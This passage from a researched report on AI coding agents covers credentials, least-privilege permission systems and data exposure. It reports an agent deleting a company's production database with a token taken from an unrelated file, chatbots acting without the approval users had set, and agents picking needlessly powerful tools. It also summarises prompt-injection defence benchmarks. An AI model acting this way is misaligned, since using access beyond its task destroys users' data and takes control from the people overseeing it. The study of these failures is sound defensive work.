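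A GitHub App's permissions are similarly fine-grained, but the app's creator chooses them. Whoever installs the app can choose only which repositories those permissions apply to. If a vendor's coding agent requests write access to issues, a customer can keep the agent out of a payments repository but cannot remove that one permission and keep the rest.

| Credential | Private repositories it can reach | Can it read code without write access? | Lifetime | Name in GitHub's records |
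|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app with `repo` | All that the user can reach | No | Until revoked | The user |
| Classic token with `repo` | All that the user can reach | No | Optional expiry | The user |
| Fine-grained token | Selected ones, under one owner | Yes | Optional expiry | The user |
| GitHub App acting for a user | Those open to both the user and the app | Yes | Can expire and renew | The user, with the app marked |
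| GitHub App acting as itself | Selected at installation | Yes | One hour | The app's bot |

GitHub recommends the finer options, but they don't cover every case. A fine-grained token cannot span several organisations or call the interface that reports test results. It also doesn't work for an outside contractor who collaborates on an organisation's repository. To use a personal token for the shop's code, a contractor therefore needs a classic one, which also gives access to the contractor's other repositories, which may include other clients' work. The shop can block classic tokens, but then the contractor's agent needs another way to access the code.

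GitHub's own MCP server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, according to GitHub (2026), it shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects any call the token doesn't permit. An agent with a fine-grained token can therefore see more tools than one with a classic token, even if it has permission to use fewer of them.

Even GitHub's narrowest permissions allow more than the task requires. The issues permission also covers labels and milestones, and it applies to the whole repository. The agent's program or the connector has to enforce any narrower limit.

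### Five places to keep a credential

The agent's program, or something it calls, has to get the credential from somewhere. The common places protect against different things:

| Where the secret is | What this protects against | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Little | Anyone who obtains the file can copy the secret |
| Environment variable | Publishing the secret along with the project's files | Any process that receives the variable can read it |
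| Operating system's keyring | Reading the secret from a copied file or a stolen disk | Programs running as the signed-in user may be able to retrieve it |
| Vault | Scattered copies that nobody can track or replace | A program that may fetch the secret can see its value |
| Separate process that makes the call | The model or its commands reading the secret | The agent can request any operation the process accepts |

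Putting a credential in an environment variable does not necessarily keep it out of files or the model's context. Many MCP configuration files have a field for environment variables, and a key typed there is saved in the file. GitHub's instructions for its MCP server include a safer version, where the file contains only a placeholder and the editor asks the developer for the token. Even then, a process that receives the token can expose it in its output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that credentials can reach a model through program output, command arguments and printed settings. It recommends that agent programs remove recognisable secrets from output before it enters the context.

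A keyring is an encrypted store that the operating system typically unlocks when the user signs in. It protects keys much better when the laptop is off than when an agent is running under the same user. A vault is a dedicated store from which programs retrieve secrets by name. It lets a company replace a key in one place and record who fetched it. The agent may still see a key kept in either store, because a command that needs the key receives it.

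When a separate process holds the credential, the agent requests an operation, and the process adds the credential, calls the application and returns only the result. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a product called Corvic Security Vault that works this way. The agent's code completed a call by naming a connector, without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated web addresses received no credential. The tests used only read requests in the researchers' own account. The paper concludes that the remaining risk lies in matters such as least privilege, approval of actions and correct configuration.

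*CapSeal* (2026) adds limits to this approach by tying each permission to a session and allowing only operations of a defined form. The process then restricts how the secret is used as well as hiding it. Without such limits, the process will carry out any operation the token allows, which may include deleting a repository.

A local MCP server runs as a separate process, but this does little to protect its key if the agent can open the file that stores it. Agyn runs each server in its own container, a partly isolated environment with its own files and processes, and supplies the key only there. The model's process runs in another container. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. Their paper describes the design and compares its features with those of other platforms, but it does not report any attempt to break the system.

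Security companies disagree on whether the agent's side or the server's side should hold the credential. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Trend Micro considers the agent's side safest in theory, if the credential is an OAuth token kept in a vault, because a server with one fixed key may give every caller the same broad access. Agyn's design keeps the credential on the server's side, away from the model. These approaches address different problems, and an intermediary that holds a separate token for each user can solve both.

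### Secrets in MCP configuration files

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, has published the best available count of badly stored credentials. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub during 2025. Of these, 2,117, or 8.8 per cent, worked when GitGuardian detected them. Google keys made up 19.2 per cent of the working secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings 14 per cent. A connection string can contain the database's address, username and password, which may be all an outsider needs to read the data.

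GitGuardian scans public commits, the saved changes to a project's files. It recognises many secrets by their format and uses machine learning to find passwords and keys without a standard one. For detectors prone to false alarms, it counts a secret only if a further check finds the first occurrence valid, and it excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates. The figure of 2,117 probably understates the number of usable secrets, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of credential. The report doesn't give the number of MCP configuration files it examined, so readers can't work out what share of developers make this mistake. The count also excludes private repositories and files that never left a laptop.

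Keys leak partly because of official advice. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular MCP servers tell developers to put keys directly into the configuration file or the command that starts the server. A developer who follows such a guide can then expose the key by committing the project's files.

Deleting the file later doesn't solve the problem if the key stays valid. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid when it found them in 2022, and over 64 per cent still worked. It says teams leave keys in place because they fear breaking the systems that depend on them. An installation token for a GitHub App expires within an hour.

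Many connectors support short-lived credentials, but far from all do. GitHub's remote MCP server has supported them through OAuth since its general release (GitHub, 2025). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 30.45 per cent used OAuth, while 29 per cent relied on fixed tokens or keys. Many others had no authentication. One of these, an internal customer-records server, let anyone who connected query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

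Developers' machines hold many more credentials than developers give an agent. GitGuardian examined secrets that malicious software had collected from 6,943 computers in an attack on software packages in late 2025. It found that 44 per cent of the machines held more than ten secrets, and that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of these computers were automated build machines rather than laptops, and machines hit by an attack are not a random sample. Still, an agent that can search files on such a machine may find credentials that nobody meant to give it.

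### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. About 30 hours later, its founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

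The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. With one call, the agent deleted the production data and the backups stored with it. The rental businesses had customers collecting cars the next morning, and PocketOS had no record of their bookings. The company restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

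Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the token had access to the whole account, the widest level available. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any authenticated request, although Railway's website already delayed the same action by 48 hours. Railway has since added the delay to the API and recovered the data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

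Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was possible. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but concedes that the creation page didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these levels restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If managing the live domains required a token for the production environment, that token might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, which it designed for third-party apps.

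Keeping the domain token in a separate process would probably have prevented this deletion, because the agent would have found no token to use. This separation would not have helped if the process had let the agent perform every operation the token allowed. The identity assigned to the agent for its staging task did not prevent the deletion, because the agent could access another credential.

### Gold's case for trusting agents with production secrets

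Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, accepts much of this risk on purpose. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (2026), he describes giving agents access to server login keys, an email password and other important credentials. The secrets are in a vault, and commands normally fetch them by name without putting their values in the model's context, but the agents can read the values if they need to.

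Gold argues mainly that production access makes work more productive, because the agent can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which Gold would otherwise have to do. Gold compares this to giving a new colleague access even though they might fall for a phishing email. Gold would not have given older models this access, but thinks the newest ones are much harder to trick with prompt injection. Gold limits the argument to trusted codebases and says that opening a random GitHub project with such access is a very bad idea.

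Gold is right that hiding a secret does not limit its use. An agent with full control of a production server can still erase the server without ever seeing the login key, and Gold calls it "silly" to think that hiding credentials removes the biggest risk. Hiding the key does help prevent leaks, which can leave it usable by strangers for years, as GitGuardian's retest shows. An agent that can only request operations loses its access when its session ends.

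The argument is weaker for mistakes. As far as either account shows, nobody tricked the agent at PocketOS, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have saved the database. Gold runs agents in containers partly because they sometimes delete the wrong directory, but says containers do not protect the production machines the agents can access. Newer models may well make fewer such errors than the one PocketOS used, but Gold gives no measurements of how often they make them, and even a rare error can be unacceptable if it destroys data the company cannot restore.

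The comparison with a new colleague also omits that companies usually give each colleague a named account, which an administrator can close without affecting anyone else's. Gold's agents use Gold's own keys and email password, so the systems they access may record their actions as Gold's.

Gold would prefer least privilege in principle but finds that current controls interrupt work too often. That complaint is fair for a long outage investigation, where nobody knows in advance what access the agent will need, but less convincing for routine work. Managing domains doesn't require permission to delete databases, and limiting a GitHub token to one repository takes a few clicks. An engineer with good backups and no customer data at stake could reasonably accept the risk of broader access in exchange for fewer interruptions, but PocketOS's customers had not been asked whether they accepted that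 risk.

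## Rules that limit an agent to what the task needs

PocketOS lost its data because a token created for managing web domains could also delete storage volumes. The principle of least privilege, which says a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, would have ruled out that token. But applying the principle requires knowing what the task needs.

An engineer can find out what access an ordinary program needs before it runs. A script that copies yesterday's orders into a report, for example, makes the same calls every night, and anyone who reads its code can list them. A coding agent's calls can't be listed in advance, because the model chooses each one after seeing the result of the last.

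*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. With a classic token that carries the broad `repo` scope, an agent can use about 40 tools on GitHub's MCP server, 16 of which can write. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A fine-grained token would fit that request, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A token that covers all three requests gives the agent more access than any one of them needs.

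Ordinary programs also often have more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found this in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Somebody could have checked the steps of those workflows in advance, so the unpredictability of agents is only part of the problem. Narrow permissions also take work to set up, and overly broad ones never produce an error message.

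*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a limit can apply: which tools the model can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, which arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much access a helper agent receives. For example, a scope that lets an agent read orders doesn't limit it to the failing order or keep the customer's address out of the result.

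Checking every call is not enough either. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising individual calls from keeping to least privilege over a whole task. When an agent's scopes accumulate, as they did on the tracker, each call can be authorised even though the agent has more access than the task needs.

### How a rule is stated, derived and enforced

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, divide permission systems into three parts, which they call specification, derivation and enforcement.

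Specification is the form of the rule. A developer might write "look only at the failing order" in plain English, pick "once" from a menu, or fill in a structured rule with the order's number. Derivation turns what the developer expressed into the rule the program applies. The program can use the developer's rule as written, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or have a model predict a rule from the request alone. Enforcement is the check on each action. Ordinary code, a second model, or a person who answers a prompt can do this. Some systems have no check and depend on the agent to comply.

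A system can enforce rules strictly but derive them badly. If a model wrongly derives a rule that covers every order, the agent will be able to read every order.

### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the permission scopes that applications already offer. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope calculates which scopes the plan requires and asks the user whether to allow any missing ones always, once, for this session, or not at all. It keeps the user's credentials itself and forwards only the calls that the granted scopes permit.

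It might seem enough to take the narrowest scope for each call and add them up. That fails when several scopes authorise the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar's programming interface. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), over all scopes v

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for each planned call, over the scopes v that cover it

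Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise. A scope covers a call if it, or a narrower scope beneath it in the application's hierarchy, authorises the call. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it allows, although a developer can substitute another measure.

Suppose the agent in the checkout example has to read the ticket, post a comment and attach a log file. The scopes and costs below are invented for illustration:

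| Scope | Read ticket | Post comment | Attach file | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issues:read` | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| `issues:write` | No | Yes | No | 8 |
| `files:write` | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| `issues:contribute` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| `projects:admin` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 |

With r, w, f, c and a standing for the five scopes in order, the problem is:

minimise 6r + 8w + 5f + 14c + 60a

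- reading: r + c + a ≥ 1
- commenting: w + c + a ≥ 1
- attaching: f + c + a ≥ 1

The answer is `issues:contribute` alone, which satisfies all three conditions at a cost of 14. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives `issues:read`, `issues:write` and `files:write`, at a total cost of 19.

Which option is better depends on how the team weights each operation. If one of the 14 operations in `issues:contribute` deletes comments, and the team counts a deletion as ten ordinary operations, the scope's total rises from 14 to 23 and the three separate scopes become the better choice.

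The result also depends on when the agent discovers its needs. Suppose the developer approved `issues:read` at the start, before anyone knew that the agent would comment. MiniScope keeps the scopes already granted and looks for the addition with the fewest operations. The pair `issues:write` and `files:write` has 13 and `issues:contribute` has 14, so MiniScope adds the pair, and the agent ends up with 19 operations. If `issues:contribute` already includes everything in `issues:read`, adding it would have left the agent with only 14, but the formula counts the six reading operations a second time.

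Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also gave five language models the same plans and asked each to choose the scopes. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, while those of Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed 2.19 times as many. The models were scored against MiniScope's own optimum, so the comparison shows how well they solve MiniScope's formula. MiniScope's calculation and checks added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time.

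Using the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues found six cases of overly broad permissions among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. In 2025, ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although the interface mentioned only reading them. The Gmail connector's permissions allowed 50 methods, when permissions for 32 would have been enough for its tools.

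### When several grants are equally small

The integer program always returns an answer, which can hide that several grants were reasonable. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked how often this happens, using the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu calls a grant minimal if no other grant sufficient for the task allows only some of the same operations. About 30 per cent of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2 per cent of those built from Google's resource groups, had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another.

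An agent that needs to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two scopes. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods across 10 services, including ones that change data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods across 27 services but is Google's read-only credential. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery` because it reaches fewer services.

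Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings are of limited help. In the two main modes, 67 to 74 per cent of these incomparable pairs have the same rating. For example, two permissions that each suffice for managing consent grants are both rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11.

Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own groupings, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent meets the problem. Google's low figure is reassuring for MiniScope, as is Xu's finding that acquiring scopes one step at a time reached the minimum for the whole job in about 99 per cent of 23,448 Google workflows. For the remaining cases, Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems better than leaving the choice to a hidden cost setting.

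### Rules on the arguments of a call

Even the smallest set of scopes can allow more than the task needs, and MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a granted scope. The approval rules in an agent's program can have the same weakness. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that Claude Code users can restrict an "always allow" rule to one project folder, but this only determines when the rule applies. A file-search tool allowed in the sales project can still search the user's whole home folder.

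Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about individual tool calls, including their arguments. In simplified notation, two rules for the checkout bug might be:

```
allow get_order     when order_id == 81734
allow post_message  when channel == "checkout-fix"
```

Progent uses ordinary code to check each call before it runs. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule mentions. The agent receives a message explaining any refusal, so it can try another way.

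Few developers would write such rules for every task, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It may then propose changes as results come in. For example, after the agent finds the order number in the ticket, the model can propose narrowing a rule that covers all orders so that it covers only that one.

Progent then compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules permit and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, the change takes effect automatically only when:

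A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. Replacing one chat channel with another counts as an expansion because it permits a call that the old rules blocked. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, whereas MCP's step-up procedure keeps adding scopes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and ASB has ten other scenarios. When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules, Progent reduced the share of planted instructions that worked from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it.

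In these runs, Progent accepted every proposed expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions depends on someone being able to refuse, so the low figures come from the quality of the model's rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5 per cent, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed that set and every expansion. Only 6 per cent of changes were expansions, but debugging would probably produce more, because a request like "fix ticket 4412" gives little indication of which systems the agent will need, whereas many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly.

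Progent can run as a proxy between a coding agent and its MCP servers. This requires no change to the agent, but calls to built-in tools such as a shell don't pass through the proxy. To cover those tools, a team has to add Progent to the agent's own code, which the user of a closed product usually can't do.

### Permissions for the data itself

A rule about the `get_order` tool applies only to that tool. If the agent can also open the order in a browser, someone has to write a second rule for the web page. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) avoids this by attaching permissions to the data, however the agent reaches it.

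Each application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, might divide years into months and days. A permission consists of a place in the tree and an action, such as reading `Year(2026)::Month(June)`, and permission for a month covers every day in it. The shop could divide an order into payment status, name and address, and let the agent read only `Order(81734)::Status`. The agent could then find out why the payment failed without receiving the address.

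When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the call's arguments to determine which permissions it needs. AC4A allows the call only if the agent holds all of those permissions. AC4A also hides the parts of a web page that the agent isn't allowed to see before sending it the page.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read June events in the calendar could not read July events or create an event in June, either through the programming interface or in the browser. It could book a flight only after the user granted permission for that flight, and it still couldn't read the credit card. The researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests, and they report neither success rates nor how much the limits hinder ordinary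 work.

Somebody also has to write the functions and page descriptions and keep them up to date, which Sharma and Grossman call the most significant practical limitation. They described Outlook's calendar page without Microsoft's help, but a redesign could break the description. The agent can still see any part of a page that no description mentions, so an omission exposes data. Permissions last until the user removes them, and the system doesn't yet support conditions such as "payments under 200 dollars".

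### Permissions for the connector

MiniScope, Progent and AC4A restrict what the agent asks for. They depend on connectors behaving as described. But a connector that runs as a local MCP server usually has all the rights of the developer's account, so one for the ticket tracker could read private files unrelated to tickets.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts an approach from Android, where each app declares the capabilities it needs. An AgentBound manifest lists the files, network addresses and secrets that a connector may use, and a separate program runs the unmodified connector within those limits. The tracker's connector would get the tracker's address and one token, but no access to the developer's documents.

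The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that software could write manifests from the servers' source code. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers. Of the manifests that received a reply, 80.9 per cent were correct as written. AgentBound blocked most of the harmful behaviour in a set of malicious test servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

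A manifest limits what the connector can reach, but not what it does there. A connector with the tracker's address and token can read a ticket and may also be able to delete one. AgentBound therefore works best alongside rules on calls or data. The manifest also has to be accurate, because one that is too narrow breaks the connector and one that is too broad leaves it with access it doesn't need.

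In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed that whoever wrote the rules was honest, and that none addressed mistakes in the rules. Even perfect enforcement of the token's permissions would not have protected PocketOS. Rashidi also found that none of the access-control papers dealt with harmless actions outside the user's request, which one study observed at rates of up to 17.1 per cent.

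### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

Rules matter less if agents already choose the least powerful tool that can do the task. Yang and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) by giving agents both a suitable tool and a more powerful alternative. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of the 544 scenarios. According to Xu, the researchers had removed scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privileges, so ambiguous cases don't explain the result.

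Xu's own experiment looks more favourable. Six frontier models chose from lists of permission grants, and they picked a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. This is compatible with Yang's results because Xu's models were choosing a grant from a list, while Yang's agents were choosing tools to complete a task. A model may be able to identify the smaller permission but still give it little weight when a more powerful tool looks likelier to work.

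Xu's models often missed the safest option. Xu scored each grant of permissions by the number of operations it allows, the number of those that write data, the services it reaches and the administrative powers it gives. In 22.1 per cent of decisions, another available grant was at least as good on all four measures as the one the model chose.

### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues propose making the choice of weaker tools part of the agent's planning. Under what they call elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily add more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each added permission expires, and while the agent holds it, it draws on a budget that refills over time. The model sees how much of the budget each permission uses when it plans, so it can compare plans by how much they would use and give back access it no longer needs.

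The price depends on the power of the operation and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The authors suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. One combination they would forbid is contact with untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something, all in the same session. If φ is the share of that combination already present, the price is multiplied by:

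s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any request that would result in all three being present.

The checkout bug shows how strict this would be. Reading the ticket counts as contact with untrusted text because it contains text from a customer. Looking up the order adds sensitive data. Posting to the team's chat changes something outside the session, so the system would refuse it, and presumably would also refuse a change to the code. Giving up database access wouldn't help, because the agent has already read the order and the session keeps that property until the program discards the agent's context. The developer would have to post the summary personally or split the work between two sessions. Rules that track data flow try to be more selective by following which information reaches which call.

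Versions of this idea for people date back to 2004, when a report for the US intelligence community proposed risk tokens for access to secret documents. Later schemes relied on employees to save their budget because overspending could lead to an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the component that issues credentials has to enforce the budget. Nobody has tested the version for agents yet, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether models would use the prices sensibly.

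### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set permissions, including Progent, MiniScope and AC4A. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Twelve systems reduced the user's effort, eleven had formal rules and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none had all three.

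This result may be out of date for Progent, because Michael and Roesner cite the August 2025 version, which they classify as a system in which users write structured rules. In the May 2026 version, a model writes the rules, a solver compares them and ordinary code enforces them, which arguably combines all three qualities. AC4A did not qualify because applications supply parts of its enforcement and could use a model there.

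Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent with a new account, then gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They tried every permission setting in a new session, withdrew the permission and tested whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

| Product | What users could set | Limits on control |
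|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, needs approval or blocked, for each permission | A model sometimes approved actions marked "needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, on request | Users could not withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | The agent used Gmail without asking |
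| Codex | Approval by the user or by an automatic reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour was the hardest to notice. With the Gmail permission set to "needs approval", Claude created a draft email without asking. The program had marked the call as needing no approval, but this was visible only in the browser's technical log. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. In Codex, by contrast, the automatic reviewer was an explicit setting, off by default.

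These findings describe how the products behaved in mid-2026, and any of the settings may have changed since. The comparison also predates ChatGPT Work. The tests involved email and files, so an agent connected to a ticket tracker or a database might behave differently.

The products were better than most research proposals at letting users change or revoke permissions later. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allowed this, and two of those, including MiniScope, allowed it only between sessions. Claude Cowork was the exception among the products. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session kept its folder access and could use it again whenever the user reopened that session. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently end that access only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

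## Data exposed in ordinary use

MiniScope, Progent and similar systems limit which calls an agent can make. The agent may still pass the result of a permitted call to people who should not have it, without an attacker and without anyone breaking an access rule. (Leaks that injected text causes are the subject of the next section.)

The customer in the checkout example gave the shop an address so it could deliver a parcel. If the agent pastes the whole order record into the team's chat, it stays within its permissions, but most customers would object to forty engineers reading their address.

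The theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains the objection. As Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, summarise it, data shared in one setting carries norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe each flow of information, and a flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the setting:

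| Parameter | Reading the payment status | Posting the address in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The orders database | The agent |
| Recipient | The agent, working for one developer | Everyone in the channel |
| Information type | Payment status | Home address |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which the data moves) | Used to repair a failed payment | None that the customer agreed to |

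In this sense, information is exposed when it flows in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, even if every access was permitted. The chat post is the obvious case, but merely fetching the address may also count, because the agent doesn't need it to fix the bug.

*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (Bagdasarian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research report co-written by Nissenbaum, applies the theory to agents. It argues that an agent's behaviour should comply with societal norms and expectations, and that engineers should design for this from the start. The report lists open research problems and does not offer a finished method.

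Researchers disagree about whether the theory suits agents. Some want to revise or replace it, while others think only its application has to change. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), the relevant settings and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent turns one instruction into actions across several services. In the checkout bug example, the agent moves between a support desk, a payments database and an engineering chat, and the shop may never have decided whether an address belongs in the chat.

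Even if a company has a rule about sharing data, the agent may lack the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases in which the model can't read the facts it needs, such as people's roles or a file's metadata. For example, a rule might forbid sharing customer data with contractors, but the agent might be unable to see that two contractors are in the channel. The program running the agent would have to look up the channel's members and either give the model that list or check the message against it, because even a more careful model would lack this information.

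### Where one order record goes

By the end of the task, there may be eight copies of some or all of the order:

| Place | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Orders database | Staff and programs with access | As long as the shop keeps orders |
| Connector | Its operator, if it runs remotely | Depends on the operator's logs |
| Agent's context | The model, which can send it to any connected tool | Until the program discards it |
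| Model provider | The provider, under its terms | At Anthropic, usually 30 days or 5 years, depending on plan and settings |
| Saved transcript on the laptop | Anyone who can open the developer's files | Up to 30 days by default in Claude Code |
| Employer's activity records | Administrators | 6 years by default for some Claude Code records |
| Chat summary | Everyone in the channel, including people who join later | Depends on the chat service's settings |
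| Test file or commit | Everyone with access to the repository | In the repository's history, even after someone deletes the file |

Disconnecting the database from the agent prevents new reads but doesn't delete any of these copies. Removing them means finding and deleting each one separately, and the developer has no direct control over several of them.

A connector's operator may receive more than the agent's query. PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* describes a field in ChatGPT that lets a connector put its own instructions into the model's context. A connector called Aleph uses the field to tell agents to call a feedback tool whenever one of Aleph's tools gives poor results. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, warns that this feedback could contain sensitive data, but it does not report an observed leak. A developer who approved a connector for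 reading records would probably not expect it to collect reports on the agent's work.

The saved transcript lets the developer resume a session, but it is easy to forget because the developer never created it deliberately. If the developer resumes the session a week later to work on something else, the order may return to the agent's context even though the database is no longer connected.

Test files are a data exposure risk particular to coding agents. A good way for an agent to check a checkout fix is to write a test that reproduces the failure, and the failed order is the most readily available data. If the agent copies the real record into the test and commits it, everyone who downloads the repository gets the customer's address. Deleting the file in a later commit does not remove it from the repository's history. The agent could avoid this by inventing a customer with the same kind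 of payment error.

### What Anthropic keeps and trains on

The terms for the provider's copy depend on the plan. For Claude Code, Anthropic set these terms as of May 2026:

| Plan | Used to train Claude? | Standard retention |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, with model improvement on | Yes | 5 years |
| Free, Pro or Max, with model improvement off | No, with exceptions | 30 days |
| Team, Enterprise or API | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days |
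| Enterprise or API with zero data retention | No, unless the customer opts in | Not stored, with exceptions |

A developer who uses a personal Pro account for the shop's code is therefore under different terms from a colleague on the company's Team plan, even if their agents fetch the same order.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the chats and coding sessions it may train on from consumer plans exclude raw content from connectors, including local and remote MCP servers. The exclusion doesn't cover data that someone copies directly into the conversation, so it probably doesn't cover an order record that a developer pastes into a message to ask about it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a summary that the model writes from the record, since the summary is part of the conversation but is not raw content.

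How the agent gets the data may therefore affect whether Anthropic can train on it. The exclusion lists connectors and MCP servers but not command-line tools, so a developer who has the agent fetch the order with a database command shouldn't rely on it. Anthropic expressly says it may use data it collects through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. A developer on a consumer plan with model improvement turned on therefore has a privacy reason to prefer a connector, in addition to its narrower permissions.

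Anthropic may still keep or use some conversations after a user turns model improvement off. It may use conversations that it flags for safety review, including to train the models its safety team uses. When a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the related conversation for up to five years, without raw connector content. The `/bug` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, which it keeps for five years. Anthropic does not mention an exclusion for connector data in its description of the command, so a developer who uses it to report a failed database call could also send the customer's order.

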